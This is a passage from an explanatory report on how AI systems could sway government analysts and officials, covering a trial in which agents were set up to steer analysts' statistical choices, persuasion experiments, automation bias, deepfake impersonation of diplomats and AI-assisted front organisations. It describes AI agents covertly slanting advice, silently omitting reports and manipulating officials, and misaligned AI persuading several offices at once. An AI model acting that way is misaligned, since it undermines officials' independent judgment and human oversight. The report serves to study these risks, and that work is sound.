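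The trial was also limited to one task, and the researchers had deliberately set up the agents to take sides, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*, which relays an Al Jazeera report. They made the agents' leanings stronger than usual to measure their influence, so an ordinary agent would probably sway analysts less often, though it might still sway some. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, people's opinions shifted even when the system had no instructions to persuade them.

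The timing of the trial's registration is another weakness. Researchers register a plan so that they cannot try several analyses and report the most striking one, and registering later gives less protection against this. This hardly matters for the 86%, since no reasonable analysis would bring it down to 50%. It matters more for the final recommendation, where the choice of analysis determines whether the p-value falls below the usual threshold. Anthropic was also studying its own product, so somebody else should repeat the trial, preferably with another company's agent.

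### Four small choices

An agent that usually gets its way on each small decision may get its way on all of them. If the four decisions were independent, an analyst would side with the agent on all four about 55% of the time (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81), compared with about 6% by chance.

The decisions probably were not independent, since some analysts will have trusted the agent more than others. Even so, the four rates mean that between 45% and 81% of analysts followed the agent on all four decisions. The upper limit is 81% because that is the share who followed it on which farms to count. The lower limit is 45% because the shares who departed from it on each decision add up to 55%.

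Suppose a neutral analysis would find that the programme raised productivity by 3%, and that each decision moves the estimate half a percentage point up or down. If an agent always favours the higher option and analysts follow it on 86% of decisions, their estimates will average about 4.4%, which is enough to justify expansion. If the agent always favours the lower option and analysts follow it equally often, their estimates will average about 1.6%, which is not enough. A reviewer who checked the decisions one by one would find each of them defensible.

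If the researchers in the trial flipped a coin for each decision separately, as Mediafax's account suggests, the agents' four leans would all push the estimate the same way only one time in eight. In most cases they would partly cancel out. The trial may therefore understate how far an agent with a consistent aim could move the final recommendation.

Intelligence analysts make similar choices when they decide which past exercises to compare with this year's, or whether two informants are really independent, and one model may influence those choices for every analyst. When Anthropic published a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, it similarly warned that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape how we understand the economy and society. The danger depends on how consistent the model is, because if it chose differently each time it ran, many of its biases would cancel out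 across a large agency.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In Kalla's eight-week experiment with 3,160 people, the hidden arguments shifted participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely views differ across the group. One conversation in which the AI system argued openly shifted views by 0.36, more than ten times as much.

Converting these results roughly into percentages makes them easier to compare with the Anthropic trial. If people start evenly split between two options, and the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations towards one option would give it about 51% support, and a shift of 0.36 would give it about 64%. Anthropic's agents got 86%. This leaves two gaps to explain, one between hidden and open political argument, and another between open political argument and the agent's advice on statistics.

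What the researchers hid helps explain the first gap. The analysts in the Anthropic trial did not know about the coin flip, but they read the agent's arguments as they were making the decision. In Kalla's study, the AI system hid the purpose of its arguments from participants. An AI system can't say very much while hiding that it is arguing. For example, if someone asked for a lasagne recipe, adding six facts about immigration would probably reveal its purpose.

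Another experiment supports this explanation. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested different ways for an AI system to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The system was much less effective when instructed to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument. Warning people that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Their belief still fell by about 9 points, and the best estimate was that the warning reduced the effect by less than 2 points, though the data were compatible with a reduction of up to 6. An AI system therefore seems to gain little by hiding its aim, and it may become much less persuasive if hiding its aim keeps it from presenting evidence. However, the experiment did not test arguments hidden in a conversation about something else.

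There are at least three possible explanations for the second gap.

One is that political views are harder to change than technical choices. People have often held their political views for years, and their friends and parties reinforce them. Few people are attached to a technical measure such as harvest per hectare. When chatbots argued openly for candidates, about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, and about one in 25 in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In the Anthropic trial, analysts who disagreed with the agent changed their choice 60% of the time. The groups and questions are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

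Another possible explanation is exposure. The analysts had an agent at hand throughout a task that took about an hour, and it gave an opinion on every important decision. Someone who uses a chatbot for eight weeks may rarely bring up politics. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask. For the study, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions from their own accounts shortly before the 2026 midterms. With the memory feature on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The study measured what ChatGPT wrote rather than what its users came to believe, but a slight lean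 towards people's existing views seems unlikely to change many minds.

But exposure cannot be measured by time alone, since one open conversation had a larger effect than eight weeks of hidden argument. The effect probably depends on whether the AI system says something relevant when a person is making up their mind.

The professional task could also explain the gap. The analysts had to choose an option, and they were working with an agent that could carry out whichever one they chose. To disagree with it, they had to find a counterargument and perhaps redo some of the work, whereas a casual user can find an argument interesting and do nothing about it.

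The two experiments differed in all three ways at once, so they cannot show which explanation is right. A useful test would keep the analysts and the agent but replace the cooperative with a question many people have firm political views on, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. If the analysts still followed the agent almost as often, the professional setting would look more important than the subject. For now, the results seem compatible, since an AI system can have a large effect when it argues openly about a decision somebody has to make and a very small one when it has to make its arguments covertly.

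### When the AI system is wrong

Following the agent in the Anthropic trial was never a mistake, because both options were always defensible. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's confident output, is more dangerous, since it can make people act on bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The official whose morning brief left out the autumn exercise would be making the second error.

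Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a national-security setting before AI agents were common. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with help from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge. If this is true of officials, a short introductory course could make some of them easier to steer. But the participants were members of the public, and identifying something is simpler than writing an assessment.

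Newer experiments let people talk to an assistant that is wrong on purpose. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, spending up to five minutes on each. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

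When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistants more, following them 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without this feedback, assistants that were always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and those that were always right 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust was high from the start, rather than building slowly as people got to know the assistant, and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

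This is worrying for intelligence work, where feedback is often slow. An analyst may wait years to find out whether a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions was right.

Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation was much more persuasive than a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A". This suggests that the analysts in the Anthropic trial were swayed partly by the agent's arguments and did not simply accept its preferences. It is not very reassuring, because arguing for the truth gave the assistants only a limited advantage, which appeared when people were already confident in their answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking resisted best.

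Asking an AI system to explain itself may not help people spot its errors either. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led from the US Army's research laboratory. They had 320 people predict, from a short profile, whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw its explanation. The explanations made people more likely to follow the prediction, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change how often people answered correctly.

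These participants got feedback after every answer, which seems to conflict with Jones's result. But GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time, so it usually made sense to follow it, and 20 test questions gave people little chance to learn when not to. People may find it harder to guard against an assistant that is usually right than one that is always wrong.

An AI assistant that is sometimes wrong may still be worth using. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people puzzles designed to mislead their intuition. Compared with people who had no AI, those with an assistant answered correctly 25 percentage points more often when it was right and 15 points less often when it was wrong, Clubic reports. By these figures, an assistant that is right more than 37.5% of the time increases correct answers overall. An agency could reasonably adopt one on that basis and still suffer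 badly from its mistakes, because missing an attack does far more harm than a hundred routine judgements do good.

An AI assistant that gives wrong information can also make people less willing to admit that they do not know. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer a difficult question. TecnoAndroid reports that deliberately wrong hints from an AI system made them much less likely to decline. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. Saying "we don't know" in an intelligence assessment can be very useful, because it may lead somebody to collect more information before acting.

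### Which experiment is closer to an intelligence desk?

An analyst who works with an AI agent all day is much more like Anthropic's participants than Kalla's. Like Anthropic's participants, the analyst is a professional who has to reach a conclusion and makes many defensible choices along the way with an agent's help. The Kalla experiment better fits a minister who uses a chatbot for small tasks and sometimes discusses politics with it. On this evidence, a slant hidden in those conversations would have little effect on the minister's views.

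But parts of an analyst's work are closer to politics than to farm statistics. Someone who has studied Iran for twenty years may have a settled view of whether its leaders want a nuclear weapon, and a reputation that depends on that view. An agent would probably find the view harder to change than a preference about weighting. It might have more success with the smaller questions that inform the view, such as which satellite images to compare or how much to trust a particular source. If so, an experienced analyst could resist the agent on the key judgement but still let it influence how they handle most of the evidence.

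Accountability could also make a difference. The participants were working on a fictional cooperative, so their mistakes had no real consequences, and they had no colleagues to criticize their work. Analysts might be more careful when troops depend on what they write. A heavy workload, or months of experience with an agent that is nearly always right, might make them less careful.

The most important untested method is omission. Anthropic's agents had to argue their case and could not distort the data, so the analysts always had something to evaluate. An agent that left out the report on the autumn exercise without saying so would give its user no argument to evaluate. Researchers could test this directly by giving working intelligence analysts a historical case with a known outcome, choosing at random which relevant report each agent leaves out, and checking whether the analysts look for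 it.

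## Can AI arguments change the minds of officials?

The analysts in the Anthropic trial chose between technical methods, but officials spend more of their time on policy, where people often have firm views. The best evidence on whether AI can change such views comes from experiments with the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

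In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. People may answer the same question slightly differently the second time, even without hearing an argument, so the researchers counted only the difference from the control group as persuasion.

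| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 12.9 points |

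The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

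The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

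The AI's lead over the coached champion debaters did fall to zero when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage came from fitting much more into the same conversation.

This advantage might be smaller in government, where people often argue through documents. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters had to compose every message live. But a lobbyist can spend a week filling a ten-page paper with facts. AI would still write the paper faster and more cheaply, but an official would not necessarily find it more convincing.

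People can agree with a proposal without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. AI got more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers had to type, which is probably not how most of them learned to raise money, and £1 is a small amount. But the donations make it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

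Most of the persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. Among the people who replied, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

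How long persuasion lasts matters more for some government decisions than for others. A minister steering a pension reform through several years of opposition would need convincing repeatedly, while one who has to sign or reject a deployment order by Friday only needs to stay convinced until then.

The study first came out in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the title cited by Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The revised title limits the claim to text-based dialogue, which fits the evidence better because the researchers did not test spoken or face-to-face conversation, where rapport and the persuader's standing may matter more. They do cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so speech alone may not help human persuaders much. But every persuader in the experiments was a stranger, and officials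 take much of their advice from people they have known for years.

### Many facts, some of them wrong

A larger study, also led by Hackenburg, had already suggested why AI is persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science* that December, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. This made the models 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to their effect.

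The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* attributes about half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness to the number of factual claims the models made. In the 2026 experiments, groups of human persuaders who made more factual claims also changed more minds, and the difference between AI and human persuaders nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims.

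These results did not require a leading company's model. Further training on examples of persuasive conversations made a small open-source model as persuasive as much larger ones. A foreign intelligence service could therefore run a persuasive model on its own computers, where leading AI companies could not detect or block its use.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Investor.bg, relaying a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, reports that when the researchers told one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. AISI stresses that this does not mean false claims are more persuasive than true ones. A model told to produce more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using less reliable ones.

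The later experiments support that reading, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. They also suggest that people are bad at noticing the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. If only 62% were accurate, the worst case that Investor.bg reports, about 14 would be wrong, and nobody could check every claim while chatting. An official has an advantage over a survey participant because the official can ask someone to check the claims before deciding, but that check would not reveal what the argument had left out.

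It is less clear that AI needs to write at length. In *Just the Facts*, the conspiracy-theory study, AI remained about as effective when the researchers told it to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its replies. One tailored message also worked about as well as a whole dialogue. This does not necessarily conflict with the debating result, because the limits in that study were much stricter, cutting the AI's messages to less than a fifth of their usual length and also slowing them down. The subjects also differ, since one good fact can refute a conspiracy theory, while an argument about housing policy usually involves several considerations that support different conclusions.

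The same study suggests that people might be about as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Most people can't do this on every subject, but a government department often can on its own. AI may therefore have less of an edge over a ministry's specialists than over a debater who spent eight hours reading about ten proposals.

### How officials respond to evidence

Officials know more about policy than most survey participants, which might make them harder to persuade. In the debating study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a relatively large amount about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The figures measure AI's lead over people rather than its total effect, so they do not show how far AI would move an expert. Even a participant who knows more than most about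 rent controls may also know far less than a housing minister.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and members of the public responded to 162 experimental treatments. He found that political scientists had overstated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. The groups do hold different opinions, but he attributes much of that to elites' characteristics, such as their education, rather than to their expertise in the subject. If Kertzer is right, the experiments with the public are a better guide to how officials would respond than they might seem. However, his treatments were mostly things like a change to a hypothetical scenario, and his findings might not apply to a long conversation with an AI system.

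Experiments have also tested how officials respond to research findings, the kind of material AI uses to persuade. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville gave policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of studies of development programmes. Participants changed their estimates more after good news about a programme than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, so an imprecise study could sway them almost as much as a precise one.

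Both biases would help an AI system trying to promote a policy. It could list every favourable result, however shaky, and leave out the margins of error. It would have more trouble talking officials out of a programme they already believed in.

*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, describes experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities that tested whether evidence changes what governments do. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and they changed their beliefs when they learned them. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

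The mayors also gave more weight to studies with larger samples, which seems to contradict Vivalt and Coville's finding about uncertainty. This may be because a sample size is easier to understand than a margin of error. If so, an official might sensibly discount a survey of 50 people but miss the weakness of a large study with a very uncertain result.

The Brazilian experiment is strong evidence that information given to one official can change policy. But it is a favourable case, because the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, brought in money, and a mayor could order them without asking many other people. A defence minister who reads a good argument for moving an armoured brigade also has to deal with allies, generals and a parliament.

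None of these experiments used AI to persuade serving officials. The AI studies tested the public, and the studies of officials used research findings that people had chosen and presented. AI could probably persuade some officials, since it persuades mainly with facts and officials do respond to facts. But we cannot use the 12.9 points measured among the public to estimate how large the effect on officials would be.

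A researcher could combine the two designs. Officials from several hundred municipalities would discuss a cheap policy with an AI system or a human specialist, or have no discussion at all. A year later the researcher would check which municipalities had adopted it. The policy would need good evidence behind it, because it would be hard to justify deliberately persuading a real government to adopt a bad one.

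### Why the effect might be small

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks changing people's existing views is even harder than getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48–75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI can produce a conversation for almost nothing, so the fairly small saving suggests that most of the money goes on reaching people.

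The 2026 midterm elections in the United States tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Karthik Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is fairly weak evidence that AI persuasion is ineffective, because advertisements are not conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

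The chatbots that some campaigns used to text voters are a closer match to the experiments. One campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, as much as the participants in the experiments did, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been only about 0.2 points. The chatbots could therefore have been as persuasive as those in the experiments and still have had no visible effect on the election.

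Tadepalli thinks the experiments also make persuasion too easy. People who volunteer for a long discussion of a policy may not feel strongly about it, and they tend to treat the AI system as a trusted source. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden argument hardly changed anyone's politics, which also shows how much the setting matters. DiResta (2026) similarly argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

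Changing a government's position is harder still, because many officials help decide it. Suppose sending reinforcements to the border requires the agreement of the general staff, the defence ministry, the foreign ministry, the finance ministry and the prime minister. If each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 33% (0.8⁵). An AI system that made one of them certain to agree would raise that chance to only 41%.

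The same rule gives much less protection against an AI system trying to prevent a decision. If the system persuades any one of the five to refuse, the reinforcements are not sent. Real governments are less rigid, and a prime minister can overrule a finance ministry. But when a decision needs many people's consent, blocking it is generally easier than bringing it about.

An official's opinion may also have less effect on what they do than a voter's does. A diplomat who comes to think a sanctions package is a mistake will usually keep defending it, because that is the job. Coalition agreements, treaties, budgets and public opinion limit what a persuaded minister can do. So even if AI changed officials' minds as easily as it changes those of survey participants, policy would probably change less than the officials' opinions.

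### A few people who are already listening

These objections are strongest against attempts to persuade millions of people, which an AI system that advises a government does not need to do. Tadepalli limits his argument to political and social-media persuasion and notes that it does not cover, for example, an AI system that controls a platform's recommendations.

One well-placed person's vote can matter much more than an ordinary voter's. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority vote, and eight of its members are each equally likely to vote either way. Those eight can vote in 256 equally likely ways, 70 of which are four-to-four ties, so the ninth member decides the outcome 27% of the time. In an election with a million other voters who are just as evenly divided, one vote decides the outcome about 0.08% of the time. Changing the committee member's vote is therefore more than 300 times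 as likely to change the result as changing one voter's.

Few committees are so evenly balanced. Members often follow the chair, in which case persuading the chair may be almost enough to decide the outcome, while an ordinary member has little influence. Either way, someone who would pay $75 to persuade a voter should be willing to pay far more to persuade the right official.

An official's own AI adviser can easily get the official's attention, as the morning brief does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI system may be unable to reach its targets because secure communication systems keep outsiders out. This limits a foreign chatbot, but an adviser that a ministry has installed already has access to those systems.

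An AI adviser could also renew its influence by returning to a subject every week, even if each conversation's effect wore off within months. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. The official might instead get bored, or notice that the adviser keeps raising the same point.

Officials may also argue less with an AI adviser than they would with a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told they were talking with a chatbot and others with a person, although an AI system wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking with a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more. Many assumed that a chatbot has a fixed position or no real opinion, so they saw little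 point in trying to change its mind.

Arguing about exercise is very different from arguing about sanctions, and officials are used to challenging advice. But they usually do so partly to get a better version from the adviser, or to win the adviser over before a meeting. They have less reason to argue with an AI system if they believe they cannot win it over.

An AI system could also persuade more than one office. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such a system could target a person and, at the same time, their close allies, constituents and social media. In the example of the five offices, if one system advised all five and raised each one's chance of agreeing from 80% to 90%, the chance that all of them agreed would rise from 33% to 59%. Making one office certain to agree would raise it only to 41%. Agreement from all five would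 also look like five separate judgements, even though the same system had influenced each one.

In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, former CIA case officer Anthony Vinci compares AI agents to the officers who recruit and run spies, because both work through sustained engagement. He writes that the KGB concentrated on powerful individuals, while today's AI influence operations try to persuade everyone. An AI adviser could combine the two approaches by engaging every senior official in a government as patiently as a case officer would.

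Powerful people have some protection that voters lack. A minister who repeats a bad argument in cabinet will face colleagues who have read the opposing brief, some of whom will have reasons to attack the argument. This protection is strongest when those colleagues get their information from sources other than the minister's. *Believe Me*, a commentary on the debating study, presents chatbots' power to persuade as a smaller concern than our not knowing whether the systems we rely on for information are honest and impartial.

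If two rival departments each used AI to prepare their case, neither would have an advantage in the number of facts it could produce. The company supplying the model would then have considerable power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A department would notice if the model refused to make its case, but it might not notice if the model argued its case slightly less well than the other side's.

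## How can AI reach officials through false identities and planted sources?

Unlike an AI adviser inside a ministry, an outsider first has to get the minister's attention, often by pretending to be somebody else. In all the cases below, human operators chose the targets and aims, and used AI to imitate a voice, polish a letter, write as an invented journalist or run fake accounts.

OpenAI grades such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message travels from where its operators first placed it. Nimmo (2020) proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* while he was head of investigations at Graphika, a social media analytics company. He later joined OpenAI.

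| Category | How far the campaign has spread | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose hundreds of accounts got reactions only from one another |
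| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream media covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | An Iranian fake story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Politicians or celebrities who repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters's false claim that Syria's White Helmets rescue group was fake |
| 6 | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which senior staff resigned |

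A campaign can move down the scale as well as up. Its category measures how far it has spread, not how much effect it has had. For example, a politician may repeat a message in a debate and everyone else may reject it. Nimmo counts hostile attention as spread too, because a rebuttal can introduce a claim to people who had never heard it.

Nimmo chose to measure how far influence operations spread because outsiders can rarely measure their effect. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, secretly organised two opposing rallies over an Islamic centre in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, about 60 people turned out against them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered the operation a success, but he could not tell whether it had achieved its aim because he did not know what the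 operators had wanted.

The scale is less useful when an operation targets one official. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral but has limits for those that do not depend on wide exposure. A forged message to one foreign minister would rank at the bottom of the scale until the minister acted on it, and would then rank at the top.

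### Impostors on the line

In June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a July 2025 State Department cable reported by the Washington Post. At least two of them received voicemails, and one received a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. The cable described the voice and text as AI-generated and said the impostor was probably trying to gain access to information or accounts. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The cable warned American diplomats about the messages but did not identify the impostor, and the press reports did not explain how the department had found out.

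An earlier attempt, aimed at Senator Ben Cardin, got further. In September 2024, when Cardin chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, his office received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister. A video call followed. According to a notice from Senate security officials, obtained by American newspapers, the man on the screen looked and sounded as Kuleba had in earlier meetings. He then asked politically charged questions about the coming election and pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin thought this was out of character and ended the call. The State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

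The impostor got a live conversation with Cardin, one of the most influential people in American foreign policy, but apparently gained nothing of value from it. He may have wanted a recording that would embarrass Cardin or Ukraine. The picture and voice were convincing enough, but his questions revealed that he was an impostor. Someone more patient, asking only what Kuleba would have asked, might have learned how the committee was likely to vote.

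Both attempts failed, but this does not show that most attempts do. Officials will probably report a caller they realise is fake, so failed attempts are more likely to become known than successful ones.

Impersonators can also succeed by making many attempts, and with AI the hundredth call costs little more than the first. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 50 chance of fooling an official, five attempts have about a 10% chance of fooling at least one person, and 100 attempts have about an 87% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because the first official to notice can warn the others, as the State Department did in its cable.

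### Two thousand dollars an hour

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a third case, which involved no cloned voice. The company identified a small network of ChatGPT accounts that it called VAGue Focus. The users wrote in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China. They used ChatGPT to translate and polish messages from three supposed organisations: Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and a consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group. In other instructions to ChatGPT, they described these organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence.

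The targets included journalists, researchers and people who knew about American policy. One message offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic and financial policy, and others offered to pay for classified documents. The users also worked on a letter to a US senator about an administration official's nomination. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the letter or the offers.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, interprets the letter in *New Report Shows How China Uses AI* (2025) as showing an intention to influence a member of Congress, or at least to gather intelligence from one. It also argues that the users were probably contractors, not officers of China's security ministry, because they asked naive questions about hacking and wrote promotional material that seemed meant for a government client.

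The operation looks amateurish in other ways. OpenAI traced only nine accounts on X and one website to it, and the menu on the website's English version still had "contact us" in Chinese. Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers on X, but the account had tweeted for three days in 2014 and then gone silent for almost a decade, which is typical of hijacked accounts.

The users' requests to ChatGPT suggest that few targets replied. OpenAI put the public part of the operation at the low end of Category 2 and said it lacked the evidence to assess the private approaches. Those approaches matter most to a government, and nobody outside the operation knows whether an official took the money.

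### An institute with borrowed experts

Officials who would ignore a stranger may still read a research institute's report. The International Burke Institute called itself an expert community based in Israel, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described it as the apparent core of a covert campaign with operators in Russia.

The institute's website listed experts including Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, as well as scholars who had died before the institute existed. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who had not known that the site was using her name. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three of the experts had worked for her own institution, the Council on Foreign Relations, and had never heard of the institute. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.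 The institute published an angry statement with no named author that disputed the press coverage but did not address UNICEF's denial.

OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site credited to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site credited one article about migration to an Australian professor of food science. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Germans call a government of socialists, liberals and greens a traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours.

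The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the articles, and told it to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. It did not write the articles themselves, so AI did little to build the institute but helped advertise it in good English.

The institute produced its own "sovereignty index", which scored countries and generally flattered Russia. One article gave the United States the highest score in the world, then accused Donald Trump of giving away some of the country's autonomy in Beijing. An index could reach officials more effectively than an essay, because a score fits easily into a table in a briefing paper, and a reader who sees it there may not ask who calculated it.

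OpenAI's findings contain no sign that any official used the index. Most posts got few views, although the campaign's channels on the messaging app Telegram generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3. It also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

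Brandt reports that Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic websites. An analyst would have less reason to doubt such a paper there than on the institute's own site.

### Dark Clark

Dark Clark, which OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026, had a better front because real researchers worked for it. The operators, also in Russia, invented a manager called Mia Clark. They used her name to hire, pay and direct people in Latin America who worked for the Social Research Center, which studied the region's relations with India.

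Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 of the centre's articles, many with original research. The staff interviewed local experts and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know who employed them. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

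Investigators could see inside the operation because its managers used ChatGPT to write their internal reports. Details about salaries, hiring and firing in these reports convinced OpenAI that the group controlled the centre and was not just watching it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of NBC News reporting.

The same reports described forgeries aimed at public institutions:

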